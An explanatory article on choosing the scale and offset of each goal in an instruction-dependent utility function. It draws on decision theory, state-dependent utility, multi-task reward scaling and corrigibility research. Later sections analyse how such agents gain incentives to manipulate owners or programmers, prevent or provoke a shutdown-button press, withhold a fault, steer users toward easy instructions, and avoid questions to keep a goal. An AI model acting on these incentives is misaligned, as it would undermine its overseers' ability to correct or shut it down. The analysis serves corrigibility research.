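# Setting the scale and offset of each goal in a utility function that depends on instructions

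## What a combined utility function is, and which of its constants are arbitrary

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome that an agent's choices might lead to, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe how people choose, and AI researchers also use them to specify what an artificial agent should pursue. If a designer wants an agent to pursue one goal under one instruction and a different goal under another, a single utility function can represent both goals by taking the instruction as an input. The designer then has to make goals with unrelated units comparable by choosing a scale and offset for each. These constants can greatly affect what the agent does before it receives its instruction, but they don't affect how it pursues either goal afterward.

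Suppose an agent runs a furniture workshop, and tomorrow its owner will tell it to make either chairs or tables. Today it can buy timber, build jigs and set up machines. Some of this preparation helps mainly with chairs and some mainly with tables, so the agent has to decide how to split the day. The right split depends on how much a chair counts relative to a table. Neither "make as many chairs as possible" nor "make as many tables as possible" specifies this, so the information has to come from somewhere else.

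### The unit and zero of a single goal

Agents mostly choose between gambles, in which each outcome has some probability. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, gives an example in which no ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. A coin flip between chocolate and no ice cream then has an expected utility of 4, vanilla for certain has 5, and a 70% chance of chocolate with a 30% chance of no ice cream has 5.6. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore prefers the 70% gamble to the vanilla, and the vanilla to the coin flip.

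Now double all the utilities and add 5, so that the outcomes stand at 5, 15 and 21. The expected utilities of the options become 13, 15 and 16.2, and their order has not changed. It never will, because for any gamble

E[a·u + b] = a·E[u] + b.

Because the probabilities sum to 1, adding b raises every option's expected utility by b, and multiplying by a positive a multiplies the differences between options by a. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. It preserves the ratios between differences in utility. For example, the gain in utility from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the gain from nothing to vanilla, both before the change (3 against 5) and after it (6 against 10).

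A change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can alter the agent's choices. If vanilla's utility rises from 5 to 7 and the others stay the same, the ranking of the three flavours doesn't change, but the agent now chooses vanilla over the 70% gamble. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so calling the second temperature twice the first is meaningless, but whichever of two temperature differences is larger in Celsius is also larger in Fahrenheit.

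In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover such a scale from an agent's choices. We assign arbitrary numbers to two outcomes, say 0 to nothing and 8 to chocolate, and then find the gamble between them that the agent likes exactly as much as vanilla. If that gamble has a 62.5% chance of chocolate, vanilla must have utility 5. The method works if the agent's preferences meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not change which of the two the agent prefers. The agent must also care only about a gamble's final probabilities, not how many stages it has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some utility function then represents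 the agent's preferences over gambles, and that any two such functions differ at most in their unit and their zero.

### One function for two goals

For the workshop agent, let u_C be the number of chairs it finishes and u_T the number of tables. These are its component goals. The combined utility function is

U = a_i·u_i + b_i,

where i is the instruction that arrives. If the owner asks for chairs, the agent's utility is a_C·u_C + b_C; if the owner asks for tables, it is a_T·u_T + b_T. The positive number a_i is the scale of goal i, and b_i is its offset.

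A designer can easily change these constants without noticing. If each table has four legs, counting legs instead of tables doesn't change a table-maker's goal, but it multiplies the scale of tables in U by four. Counting all the tables the workshop owns, including 20 already in the storeroom, doesn't change a table-maker's behavior either, but it adds an offset of 20 table-units to U under the table instruction and nothing under the other.

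An agent like this has a single utility function U, which stays the same when the owner gives an instruction. The instruction is part of the outcome, so "told to make chairs, made twelve chairs" and "told to make tables, made twelve chairs" are different outcomes with different utilities, much as carrying an umbrella is worth more to most people in the rain. Once the owner has asked for chairs, every outcome the agent can still reach is in the chair branch, where U is a positive affine transformation of u_C, so the agent does exactly what a pure chair-maker would do. This is why, from outside, the agent seems to switch between two utility functions when the owner speaks.

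This way of writing an agent's goals is common in work on shutting down AI systems. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave an agent one utility function for the case where its programmers leave a shutdown button alone and another for the case where they press it, and joined the two into a single function of the agent's actions and the button. A later note, *Indifference utility functions*, has a version for a change from any goal u to any goal v:

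(1 − I)·u + I·(v + C).

Here I equals 1 if someone presses the button and the change goes through, and 0 otherwise. The offset, C, is an added compensation. Both scales are implicitly set to 1, so they don't appear in the formula. The effect of a scale of 1 depends on the arbitrary choice of units for u and v.

An agent with a combined function differs from an agent that has one goal now and may receive another later. Goldstein's draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* describes an AI that values only paperclips, at 1 unit of utility each, and has made 500 of them. It will make 500 more if it keeps its goal, or 500 staples if it accepts a new one. Under its current goal, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 500, so it refuses to switch. The utilities that the new goal assigns don't affect this decision, because the agent evaluates both options using only its current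 goal.

Goldstein proposes that the agent average its present and future utility functions, which makes the size of the numbers matter. He supposes that the new goal assigns 10 units to each staple. Switching then scores 2,750, the average of 500 and 5,000, while staying scores 1,000, so the agent switches. At 1 unit per staple, switching would score 500 and the agent would stay. The break-even point is 3 units. An agent whose only goal was making staples would behave the same at 1, 3 or 10. Goldstein's average differs from U, which uses only the goal that matches the instruction, but both put two goals into one sum, so behavior can depend on a number that had no effect when there was only one goal.

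Some writers doubt that one fixed function describes real agents well. *Is strong coherence anti natural* argues that humans and animals, and perhaps learning systems generally, have values only in the sense of "contextual influences on decision making". The post draws on shard theory, which holds that values are learned heuristics that activate more strongly in situations like those that reinforced them. A workshop agent of this kind would have one set of habits triggered by the word "chairs" and another triggered by "tables", and it might never compare the two.

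The combined function can absorb this by including the context in the outcome, but that shows little about the agent. As the textbook chapter *Utility* points out, no pattern of behaviour can violate expected utility maximisation by itself, because one can always suppose that the agent has a basic desire to display that pattern. A more useful test is what the agent does before it has heard from the owner. If its purchases of timber reflect a steady rate of exchange between future chairs and future tables, some values of a_C and a_T describe it. Otherwise no values fit, and it is pointless to ask which are correct. An agent built to maximise U, by contrast, has these constants by construction, whether or not anybody thought about them.

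### Counting the constants

With n possible instructions, U contains n scales and n offsets, or 2n constants. Two of them are arbitrary, just as the unit and zero of a single goal are. Multiplying U by a positive number k and adding c changes every scale to k·a_i and every offset to k·b_i + c, but doesn't change the agent's choices. A designer can therefore set any one scale to 1 and any one offset to 0, which leaves 2n − 2 constants that can affect behaviour. With five goals there are eight such constants, and with a single goal there are none, which agrees with von Neumann and Morgenstern.

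Setting a_C = 1 and b_C = 0 leaves the workshop agent with two constants. The scale a_T is the number of chairs that one table counts for, and the offset b_T is a bonus, measured in chairs, that the agent receives for being told to make tables. Without that convention, the two quantities are the relative scale a_T/a_C and the difference of offsets in units of a_C, (b_T − b_C)/a_C.

Rescaling U as a whole leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but rescaling one branch separately can change them, even though each component goal could be rescaled freely when it stood alone. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a shutdown function that has only two values, a high one if the agent shuts down and a low one if it does not. On its own, this function represents the same preference for any two numbers, so long as the first is larger. In the combined function, the choice of numbers matters.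 If the high value is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, and if it is too low, the agent has a reason to prevent the press. In the notation used here, the difference between the two values is the scale of the shutdown goal and the low value is its offset.

### When each constant matters

Whether a constant that can affect behaviour actually does so depends on the agent's situation. Let p_i be the probability that instruction i arrives, and let m_i be the attainable utility under it, meaning the expected value of u_i that the agent can still reach if that instruction comes. Before the instruction, the agent's expected utility is

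E[U] = Σ p_i·(a_i·m_i + b_i).

| The agent's situation before the instruction | Constants that affect its choices | How many, for n goals | For two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the instruction and cannot change it | None | 0 | 0 |
| It is uncertain of the instruction and cannot influence it | Relative scales | n − 1 | 1 |
| It can influence which instruction arrives | Relative scales and differences of offsets | 2n − 2 | 2 |

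In the first situation, only one branch applies, and the agent simply maximises that branch's goal. In the second, the offsets add the same total whatever the agent does, but the scales affect how it divides its preparation between the goals. In the third, the agent's actions change the probabilities p_i, so the offsets no longer cancel, and the agent may have a reason to influence the instruction in favour of the branch with more utility.

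Economists call the second situation state-dependent utility, because the value of a payoff depends on which state of the world occurs. They usually try to infer the constants from someone's choices rather than set them. As Drèze explains, probabilities and scales enter expected utility only as products, so choices alone cannot separate them. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a short proof. Replacing each probability p_i with any other positive probability q_i, and multiplying the matching utility by p_i/q_i, leaves the expected utility of every option unchanged.

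If the workshop agent thinks chairs and tables equally likely and has both scales at 1, it prepares exactly like an agent that gives tables a probability of one third and a scale of 3/2, and chairs a probability of two thirds and a scale of 3/4. Someone watching it stock timber for tables therefore cannot tell whether it expects to make tables or gives them a larger scale. Similarly, if the designer doubles the scale of tables, the effect on preparation is the same as doubling the odds that the owner will ask for them.

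A person's influence over the outcome can partly separate the probabilities they assign to states from the scales of their utility in those states. In Drèze's example, a sailor means to cross from Bermuda to the Azores with a storm building. From his bets on the voyage alone, we can't separate how likely he thinks a dismasting is from how much money would matter to him after one. But he can also take on a volunteer crew, which makes a dismasting less likely relative to minor damage, and his choices between bets with and without the crew give information about the relative scales of those two states. Drèze proves that a person's choices determine the relative scales if their available actions can shift the probability of every state in enough independent ways and don't change their preferences within each state. Baccelli argues that the scales can be found without this kind of influence, but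 he relies on models of choice other than expected utility, so his argument offers little help with an agent that maximises U.

An agent's row in the table depends on its options, not on its designer's intentions. A workshop agent that can only order timber is in the second row. If it gains a telephone and some idea of what persuades the owner, it moves to the third row. Its utility function is the same, but its offset is no longer harmless. Soares and colleagues observe something similar about shutdown buttons. They write that it is straightforward to make a simple program stop when someone presses the button, and that the trouble starts only with agents capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

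## How relative scale divides effort when the instruction is uncertain

Suppose the workshop agent can order timber, build jigs and sharpen saws today but cannot reach the owner before tomorrow. Nothing it does changes the chance that the owner will ask for chairs, so the offsets don't affect its choice. How it divides its day depends on the two scales and on how likely it thinks each instruction is.

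### The product of probability and scale

Let x be a plan for the day, and write m_i(x) for the attainable utility under instruction i once the agent has carried out that plan. The agent compares plans by

E[U | x] = Σ p_i·(a_i·m_i(x) + b_i) = Σ p_i·a_i·m_i(x) + Σ p_i·b_i.

No plan changes the last sum, which leaves the agent to maximise

Σ p_i·a_i·m_i(x).

If the designer gave the agent a bonus worth a million chairs for being told to make tables, the agent would still order the same timber.

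With two instructions, only the ratio of the two products matters:

(p_C·a_C) / (p_T·a_T) = (p_C/p_T) × (a_C/a_T).

The first factor on the right is the odds of chairs and the second is the relative scale.

The ratio of the scales matters only when more chairs would mean fewer tables. Sharp saws, for example, help with both. The agent prefers a plan that allows eight chairs or eight tables to one that allows seven of either, at any positive scales. If most useful preparation in a workshop helps with both, a designer could get the relative scale badly wrong and see little harm.

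### Dividing a hundred hours

Suppose the workshop has 100 hours of labour to divide today between preparing chairs and preparing tables. If the owner asks for chairs, the number the agent can finish is the square root of the hours it spent on chairs, and the same goes for tables. One hour allows one chair, four hours allow two, and all 100 allow ten, so each further hour adds less than the last.

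At the best split, an extra hour must add the same expected utility on either side, since otherwise the agent would gain by moving an hour across. An extra hour on chairs adds about p_C·a_C/(2√h_C), where h_C is the hours already spent there, and an extra hour on tables adds p_T·a_T/(2√h_T). Setting these equal gives

h_C / h_T = ((p_C·a_C) / (p_T·a_T))².

The table below keeps the table scale at 1.

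| Chair scale | Probability of chairs | Ratio of products | Hours on chairs / tables | Pieces ready if the owner asks for chairs / tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 50 / 50 | 7.1 / 7.1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 80 / 20 | 8.9 / 4.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 50 / 50 | 7.1 / 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 99 / 1 | 10 / 1 |

Lowering the probability of chairs from 1/2 to 1/3 halves the odds, from 1:1 to 1:2, which exactly cancels a doubled chair scale. Halving the probability to 1/4 would more than cancel the doubling, because the odds would fall to 1:3 and the agent would spend only 31 hours on chairs.

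An agent with a very large scale on a rare instruction spends nearly all its time preparing for that instruction. If the probability of being asked for chairs is 0.001 and their scale is 10,000, the agent devotes 99 hours to chairs. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the owner then asks for tables and gets one, instead of the ten that full preparation would have allowed. This plan is right if a chair in the rare case really is worth 10,000 tables, but it depends heavily on the probability. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the agent should split its time evenly at the same scale. A designer who attaches a huge scale to an emergency instruction is relying on an estimate of how rare the emergency is, and such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

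Changing the list of possible instructions can also change how the hours are divided. Suppose the owner may ask for chairs, oak tables or pine tables, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and all scales are equal. If the two kinds of table need separate preparation, the hours are divided in proportion to the square of each probability times its scale, and chairs get 67 hours. If the same jigs and timber serve both kinds of table, the products for the two tables are added before squaring, and chairs get 50 hours, as before.

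### How much a wrong scale costs

The 80/20 split depends on how quickly extra hours lose their value. If the benefit of preparation grows with the logarithm of the hours, doubling the chair scale moves the agent from 50 hours on chairs to 67. If it grows with the hours raised to the power 0.9, the agent moves to 99.9 hours. With linear returns, where every hour adds as much as the one before, all 100 hours go to the goal with the larger product of probability and scale. A relative scale of 1.01 then has the same effect as one of 100, and at exactly 1 the agent has no preference among splits. Where returns increase, as they might if half a production line is useless, no pair of scales makes an even split the best plan, so a designer who wants the agent to hedge needs another method.

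A large change in how the agent splits its hours doesn't always cause a large loss. Suppose the designer values a chair and a table equally, and the two instructions are equally likely. With square-root returns and the right scales, the agent has on average 7.07 pieces ready of the kind the owner asks for. If the designer mistakenly doubles one scale, the average falls by 5%. If the designer counts table legs instead of tables, the table scale is four times too large, so the agent spends 94 hours on tables and the average falls by 14%. Even an agent that ignores one instruction loses only 29%. With linear returns, the average is the same at every split, although an agent that puts all its hours into chairs has nothing ready if the owner wants tables.

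The loss can be much larger when the mistaken scale favours an unlikely instruction. If the scale is again 10,000 but the designer in fact values chairs and tables equally, the agent could have had almost ten pieces ready on average but has only one. So mistakes in scale do the least harm between instructions that are about equally likely, and large scales on rare instructions deserve the most care.

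### Why neglect of tables has two explanations

Someone who sees that the agent spent 80 hours on chairs and 20 on tables can calculate that probability times scale is twice as large for chairs as for tables, but can't calculate the probability and scale separately. The agent may think the two instructions are equally likely and value a chair as much as two tables, or it may value them equally and think there is a 2/3 probability that the instruction was to make chairs.

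We can't tell these two agents apart by giving them news about the instruction. Suppose they hear a rumour that is three times as likely to spread when the owner wants tables as when the owner wants chairs. The rumour divides each agent's odds that the owner wants chairs by three, so each ratio of products falls from 2 to 2/3, and both agents move to 31 hours on chairs. Offering them bets fails for a similar reason. Any prize that matters to the agent has to help with chairs or tables, and the value of that help already includes the scale we are trying to find.

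Economists met this problem when studying insurance. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) studied people who insure things that money cannot replace, such as life, health and heirlooms. A given sum may be worth more or less to them after the loss than before it. One can work out an "evaluation function" from a person's choices, which gives each prize in each state of the world one number, the probability of the state multiplied by the utility of the prize. Kenneth Arrow had met the same difficulty in his 1974 work on insurance and avoided it by assuming objective probabilities.

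Complete neglect is ambiguous in the same way. Karni and Schmeidler point out that a person may be indifferent to what happens in some state because they give it zero probability, or because all the available prizes are equally good to them once it occurs. A workshop agent that does nothing for tables might be certain that the owner won't ask for them, or it might believe that no preparation will increase the number of tables. If returns are linear, a third possibility is that the table product is only slightly smaller than the chair product.

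*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that when equal scales fit the choices, any other belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits them just as well, given suitably rescaled utilities. Assuming equal scales makes the description simpler, but the choices give no further reason to believe that the scales are equal.

Baccelli uses an example from earlier work to show how this assumption can mislead. A person can bet on or against an event in either of two currencies. The currencies trade one for one if the event happens, but otherwise a unit of the first is worth half a unit of the second. The person is indifferent between a bet on the event and a bet against it when both pay in the first currency. An observer who assumes that money in the first currency has the same value whether or not the event happens concludes that the event has probability 1/2, while an observer who assumes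 this of the second currency concludes that the probability is 1/3. Both calculations are correct, but each observer has fixed the relative scale by choosing a currency, much as the designer of the workshop agent does by deciding to count tables or legs.

### Evidence that would separate them

If we know either factor, we can get the other by division. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes this as a duality between identifying beliefs and identifying the relative marginal utilities of different states. In the 80/20 workshop, if the agent puts the probability of chairs at 1/2, the relative scale must be 2.

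One way to do this, used by Karni and Schmeidler, is to ask the person to rank options under stated probabilities instead of their own. For example, before hearing the weather forecast, a football fan can say whether they would prefer the stadium or the television if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain. Such answers yield a utility for each prize in each state that does not depend on the person's own beliefs. Dividing the evaluation function by these utilities gives one number for each state, and these numbers, rescaled to sum to 1, are the person's probabilities.

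In the workshop, the agent's actual choices imply an evaluation of 2 for a chair and 1 for a table. Suppose we tell the agent that a fair coin will decide the instruction. If it still spends 80 hours on chairs, its relative scale of chairs to tables is 2, and it already thought the two instructions were equally likely. If it switches to 50 hours on chairs, its scales are equal, and it previously thought the chair instruction had a probability of 2/3.

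The method requires the person's real preferences to be consistent with their preferences under the stated probabilities. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) makes this condition an axiom of its theory. Using the method fully is demanding, because the fan must also compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with sitting at home in the sunshine. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to think of a real situation in which anyone faces that choice.

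This can be easier with an artificial agent. A designer who wrote U explicitly can read the scales, and one who controls the agent's probabilities can set them to 1/2 and watch what it does. If the agent is a trained system with no such constants to read, the designer has to rely on it believing what it is told about the coin. If it suspects that the coin favours chairs, the 80 hours could again reflect its probabilities as well as its scales.

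The other source of evidence is influence over the state. The sailor who can take on a volunteer crew was one of Drèze's examples. *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (Drèze, 1987) gives another, which shows the need to check first whether someone is influencing the state or his utility depends on it. An archer with a real chance of winning an Olympic event is indifferent between staking $100 on winning, on losing and on a coin landing heads. With $100,000 at stake, he might not be indifferent. He might aim to miss to collect the prize for losing, which would be influencing the state. Or winning might turn him from a contented gym teacher into a rich seller of sports equipment with a different attitude to money, in which case his utility depends on the state.

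Drèze has a test for influence. An archer is told that a coin will decide whether he gets $100,000 for winning or for losing, and is asked whether he wants it tossed before or after the contest. If he insists on before, he presumably means to aim according to the result. The equivalent test in the workshop is to offer the agent ten finished pieces that will count under only one of the two instructions, with a coin deciding which. If the agent cannot influence which instruction the owner gives, the pieces only add a fixed amount to one branch, and it makes no difference when the coin is tossed. An agent that wants to know the result early has probably found some way to affect what the owner asks for.

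His test for state-dependent utility is less useful here. It replaces the $100 with an equal chance of $20 or $200. To pass, an archer who finds the two equally good when they depend on winning must also find them equally good when they depend on losing. The test detects a change in the archer's attitude to risk, but not a pure difference in scale. Doubling every utility in one state doesn't change any preference between gambles within that state, so an agent that counts each chair double would pass.

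If the agent has some influence over the owner, we can find its relative scale without knowing its probabilities. We first stock the workshop with finished chairs and tables until the agent has no incentive to influence the owner either way. Both branches are then worth the same to it, offsets included. Next, we add ten finished chairs, which count only in the chair branch. If we must then add 20 finished tables, which count only in the table branch, to make the agent indifferent again, a chair counts for two tables. The offsets cancel because they are the same before and after we add the furniture.

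This leads to the odd conclusion that we can define someone's probability for an event precisely only when they choose that probability themselves. Baccelli quotes Drèze as openly accepting this. *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey by Drèze and Rustichini, suggests using hypothetical preferences for people who cannot influence the probability. The agent in this section cannot reach the owner, so it is left with the coin or the source code.

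### Reward size when one network learns many tasks

Something similar happens when a developer trains one neural network on many tasks, which compete for the network's limited capacity. Each task's frequency corresponds to a probability, and the size of its rewards corresponds to a scale. The comparison is loose, since a training algorithm divides the capacity rather than an agent planning ahead, but researchers have measured how much the size of the rewards matters.

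Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single network to play 57 Atari video games. The updates to the network are proportional to the size of the returns, which vary widely between games. The average return they tracked passed 2,500 in one game and never exceeded 15 in another. The ordinary agent reached a median score of 0.3% across the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The median rose to 107.0% when they subtracted each game's average return and divided by its standard deviation, so that all the games had a similar effect on learning.

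Before this work, developers usually handled the problem by clipping, which limits rewards to a small fixed range. With clipping, the ordinary agent reached 59.7% and the normalised one 110.7%. Clipping also changes the goal, because the agent learns to collect frequent rewards when it should collect large ones. Hessel and colleagues trained another agent with the extra network outputs that the method needs, but without rescaling, to check that those outputs didn't cause the gain. That agent did slightly worse than the ordinary one. This is good evidence that reward scale alone can decide which tasks a network learns.

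A more recent case comes from training language models to answer mathematics questions. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the algorithm subtracts the average for that question and divides by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division introduces a bias. When nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it increases the weight of very easy and very hard questions. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a question's effect on the model is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to the square of the standard deviation without it. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time therefore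 has 60% as much effect as one it gets right half the time, compared with 36% without the division.

The evidence that this reweighting changes what a model learns is weaker than in the Atari case. When Liu and colleagues removed the division while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. But they also removed a term that divided by the length of each answer and so penalised long wrong answers less, and removing that term is the more likely cause of the shorter answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* isolates the division in a simulation with 6,000 questions, where 17.0% of GRPO's total update goes to questions with a success rate below 10% or above 90%. Each simulated question has its own parameter, though, so the questions don't share capacity as they would in a real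 network.

Dividing by the standard deviation fixed the Atari agent's problem, but Liu and colleagues consider it a flaw in the mathematics training. Points in one video game have no natural exchange rate with points in another, so the developer has to supply one. In the mathematics training, a correct answer already counts 1 on every question, so rescaling each question overrides an exchange rate that the developer may have wanted to keep. A later section discusses whether such formulas are a good way to choose scales.

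### Doubling a scale to see what changes

A designer can find out where a scale matters by doubling it, keeping the probabilities and options fixed, and listing the preparations that change. In the hundred-hour workshop, doubling the chair scale from a_C to 2·a_C moves 30 hours from tables to chairs but doesn't change how much the saws are sharpened. Doubling the odds of chairs instead should produce the same list. If it doesn't, either the agent isn't maximising U or the new odds have changed something else it believes.

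Halving the scale is also worthwhile, because some choices change only when the scale moves in one direction. Suppose the agent can afford either a lathe, to make three more chairs, or a planer, to make two more tables. If the instructions are equally likely, it buys the lathe whenever 3·a_C is greater than 2·a_T. It already buys the lathe when the scales are equal, so doubling the chair scale changes nothing, but halving it makes the agent buy the planer.

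The list also helps a designer choose the scale. Doubling the chair scale means the workshop makes 2.6 fewer tables on the days when the owner wants tables and 1.9 more chairs on the days when the owner wants chairs. It is easier to judge whether that trade is worthwhile than to say whether a chair should count for one table or two. A designer who knows the split they want can also work backwards to the scale. With equal probabilities and square-root returns, 60 hours on chairs and 40 on tables requires a relative scale of √(60/40), or about 1.22.

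A final check is to raise one of the offsets and change nothing else. The agent's list of preparations should stay the same. If the list changes, some of the agent's options must affect which instruction the owner gives.

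## How the agent comes to favour the instruction with more attainable utility

If the workshop agent has a telephone, it can ring the owner this evening and mention that chairs are selling well, or that the oak for the tables is late. The value of such a call to the agent depends on the difference between the two branches of its utility function.

### What a shift in probability is worth

If a call makes instruction 1 more likely by δ and changes nothing else, the first branch gains δ of probability and the second loses as much, so the agent's expected utility rises by

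δ·[(a_1·m_1 + b_1) − (a_2·m_2 + b_2)].

The gap is the expression in square brackets. The agent will give up any amount of utility smaller than δ times the gap to make instruction 1 more likely, and if the gap is negative, it will give up utility to make instruction 1 less likely. Steering the instruction means acting on the gap in this way.

Suppose the workshop could finish 10 chairs or 6 tables tomorrow. With both scales at 1 and no offsets, the agent can get 4 more units of utility if the owner asks for chairs than if the owner asks for tables. A call to the owner that raises the probability of the chair instruction from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.4 of a chair, so the agent makes the call unless the lost work would be worth more than that. The agent values a chair and a table equally, and favours the chair instruction only because it can make more chairs.

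| Constants | Chair branch | Table branch | Gap | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales 1, no offsets | 10 | 6 | 4 | Steer toward chairs |
| Scales 1, table offset 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Leave the owner alone |
| Table scale 2, no offsets | 10 | 12 | −2 | Steer toward tables |
| Table scale 2, table offset 4 | 10 | 16 | −6 | Steer toward tables, and pay more to do it |

An offset of 4 removes the incentive, and doubling the scale of tables reverses it. The last row shows the effect of balancing the branches and then changing a scale without updating the offset. At a table scale of 2, the balancing offset is −2. The right offset also depends on what the workshop can make. If a delivery of planks raises the attainable number of tables from 6 to 8, an offset of 4 no longer balances the branches, and the agent has a reason to steer toward tables.

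An agent can have a reason to influence the owner even when the gap is zero. In the hundred-hour workshop, an agent with equal scales and equally likely instructions can finish 7.1 pieces of either kind, so the gap is zero. But if the agent could make the owner 90% likely to ask for chairs, it would spend 99 hours on chairs and have 9.1 pieces of the requested kind ready on average. It would gain just as much by doing the same with tables. The formula doesn't capture this gain because it holds m_1 and m_2 fixed, while an agent that expects to sway the owner prepares for the instruction it means to get. A fixed offset can't remove the incentive, since a bonus on one branch only affects which instruction the agent tries to bring about.

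Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation* that an AI that takes instructions from users will, by default, forecast more success if it receives easier ones, which gives it an incentive to influence what users ask for. This incentive remains even if the designer gives every goal the same scale, with 1 for completing an instruction and 0 for failing. The attainable utility of an instruction is then the probability of completing it. If the agent is 95% sure of completing an order for chairs and 60% sure of completing one for tables, it expects 0.35 more utility from the chairs, so it still has a reason to talk the user into ordering them.

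### How much shutting down should be worth

In the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody has pressed the button, the agent follows its normal goal. The shutdown goal has a high value, c_high, and a low value, c_low. The agent will always shut down after a press, so a press is worth c_high to the agent, and c_low does not affect its first action.

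Theorem 1 in their paper compares a default action with a manipulation that does worse on the normal goal but makes a press less likely. The agent prefers the manipulation if c_high is below some threshold. Theorem 2 concerns a manipulation that makes a press more likely, which the agent prefers if c_high is above some threshold.

To find the thresholds, let v be the default action's utility if nobody presses the button, and χ the amount by which the manipulation lowers it. Let δ be the size of the change in the probability of a press, and q the probability that nobody presses after the manipulation. The agent acts to prevent the press when

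c_high < v − q·χ/δ

and acts to cause it when

c_high > v + q·χ/δ.

Suppose the default action yields 10 if there is no press and leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. One manipulation yields 9 if there is no press and cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. The default is worth 5 + 0.5·c_high and the manipulation is worth 8.1 + 0.1·c_high, so the agent chooses this manipulation if c_high is below 7.75. Another manipulation also yields 9 if there is no press, but raises the chance of a press to 0.9. It is worth 0.9 + 0.9·c_high, so the agent chooses it if c_high is above 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent takes the default action.

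The safe band for c_high extends 2.25 below the default yield of 10 but only 0.25 above it, so a designer here has less room to set c_high too high than too low. The band is lopsided because manipulating reduces what the agent gets only if nobody presses the button. After a press, the agent gets c_high whatever it did before. This reduction will therefore probably affect an agent that prevents the press but not one that causes it.

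Soares and colleagues note that c_high must come closer to the attainable normal utility as manipulation gets cheaper. With the same probabilities, the band shrinks in proportion to the cost:

| Cost of manipulating | Safe values of c_high |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 to 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 to 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 to 10.0025 |
| 0 | 10 exactly |

Giving the agent another option can narrow the band but never widen it, because c_high has to be safe against every manipulation the agent could try. A value that worked for a clumsy agent may fail once the agent becomes more persuasive, even if its utility function hasn't changed. Inside the band, the gap is still usually nonzero. At c_high = 9, the agent prefers that nobody press the button, and it will make a press less likely whenever doing so loses it no utility, for example by not mentioning a fault.

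Not every action that fits these theorems is sinister. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that works extra hard to make sure a subagent it built will obey shutdown commands, which could reassure the programmers and so make them less likely to press the button. But they think too large a c_high could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to convince the programmers to press it.

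In this example, setting c_high = 10 removes the gap. To choose that number, the designer has to know how much utility the agent could get from its normal goal, and that amount changes with the agent's prospects. The next section describes how Soares and colleagues replace the constant with a compensation that adjusts as those prospects change.

Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result that doesn't depend on the numbers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the result for an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it prefers higher chances of better prospects, and that it doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what follows when nobody presses, and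 reliably causes the press if it prefers what follows a press. Because interfering carries no penalty for the agent, there is no safe band of small differences in utility within which it would leave the button alone.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but thinks it leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that respects human preferences would also prefer a future in which it complied to one in which it defied the request. In terms of the gap, the request lowers the value of carrying on, perhaps by enough to make the agent want to shut down.

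How much this helps depends on the agent's goal. A request to stop doesn't reduce the number of chairs that a pure chair-maker expects to finish, so it has no such effect on that agent's gap. Thorstad grants that his opponents could defend an assumption of this kind, but he thinks they haven't yet done so. In his model, the human also makes the request before the agent acts, so the model doesn't cover an agent that can influence whether the request comes, such as a workshop agent with a telephone.

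### Avoiding a question to keep a goal

An agent can also steer by choosing what to find out. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that begin unsure which goal is correct and learn by asking people. In its example, "Cake or Death", the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 each to a goal that counts cakes and a goal that counts deaths, and weights the goals by those probabilities. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it does either, it can ask which goal is correct without losing any utility, and the answer will settle the question.

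In the naive form of the problem, the agent judges its later actions by its present values. If it asks, there is a 50% chance that it will hear "cake" and bake one cake, worth 0.5 by its present values. Otherwise it will hear "death" and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths for certain and get 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

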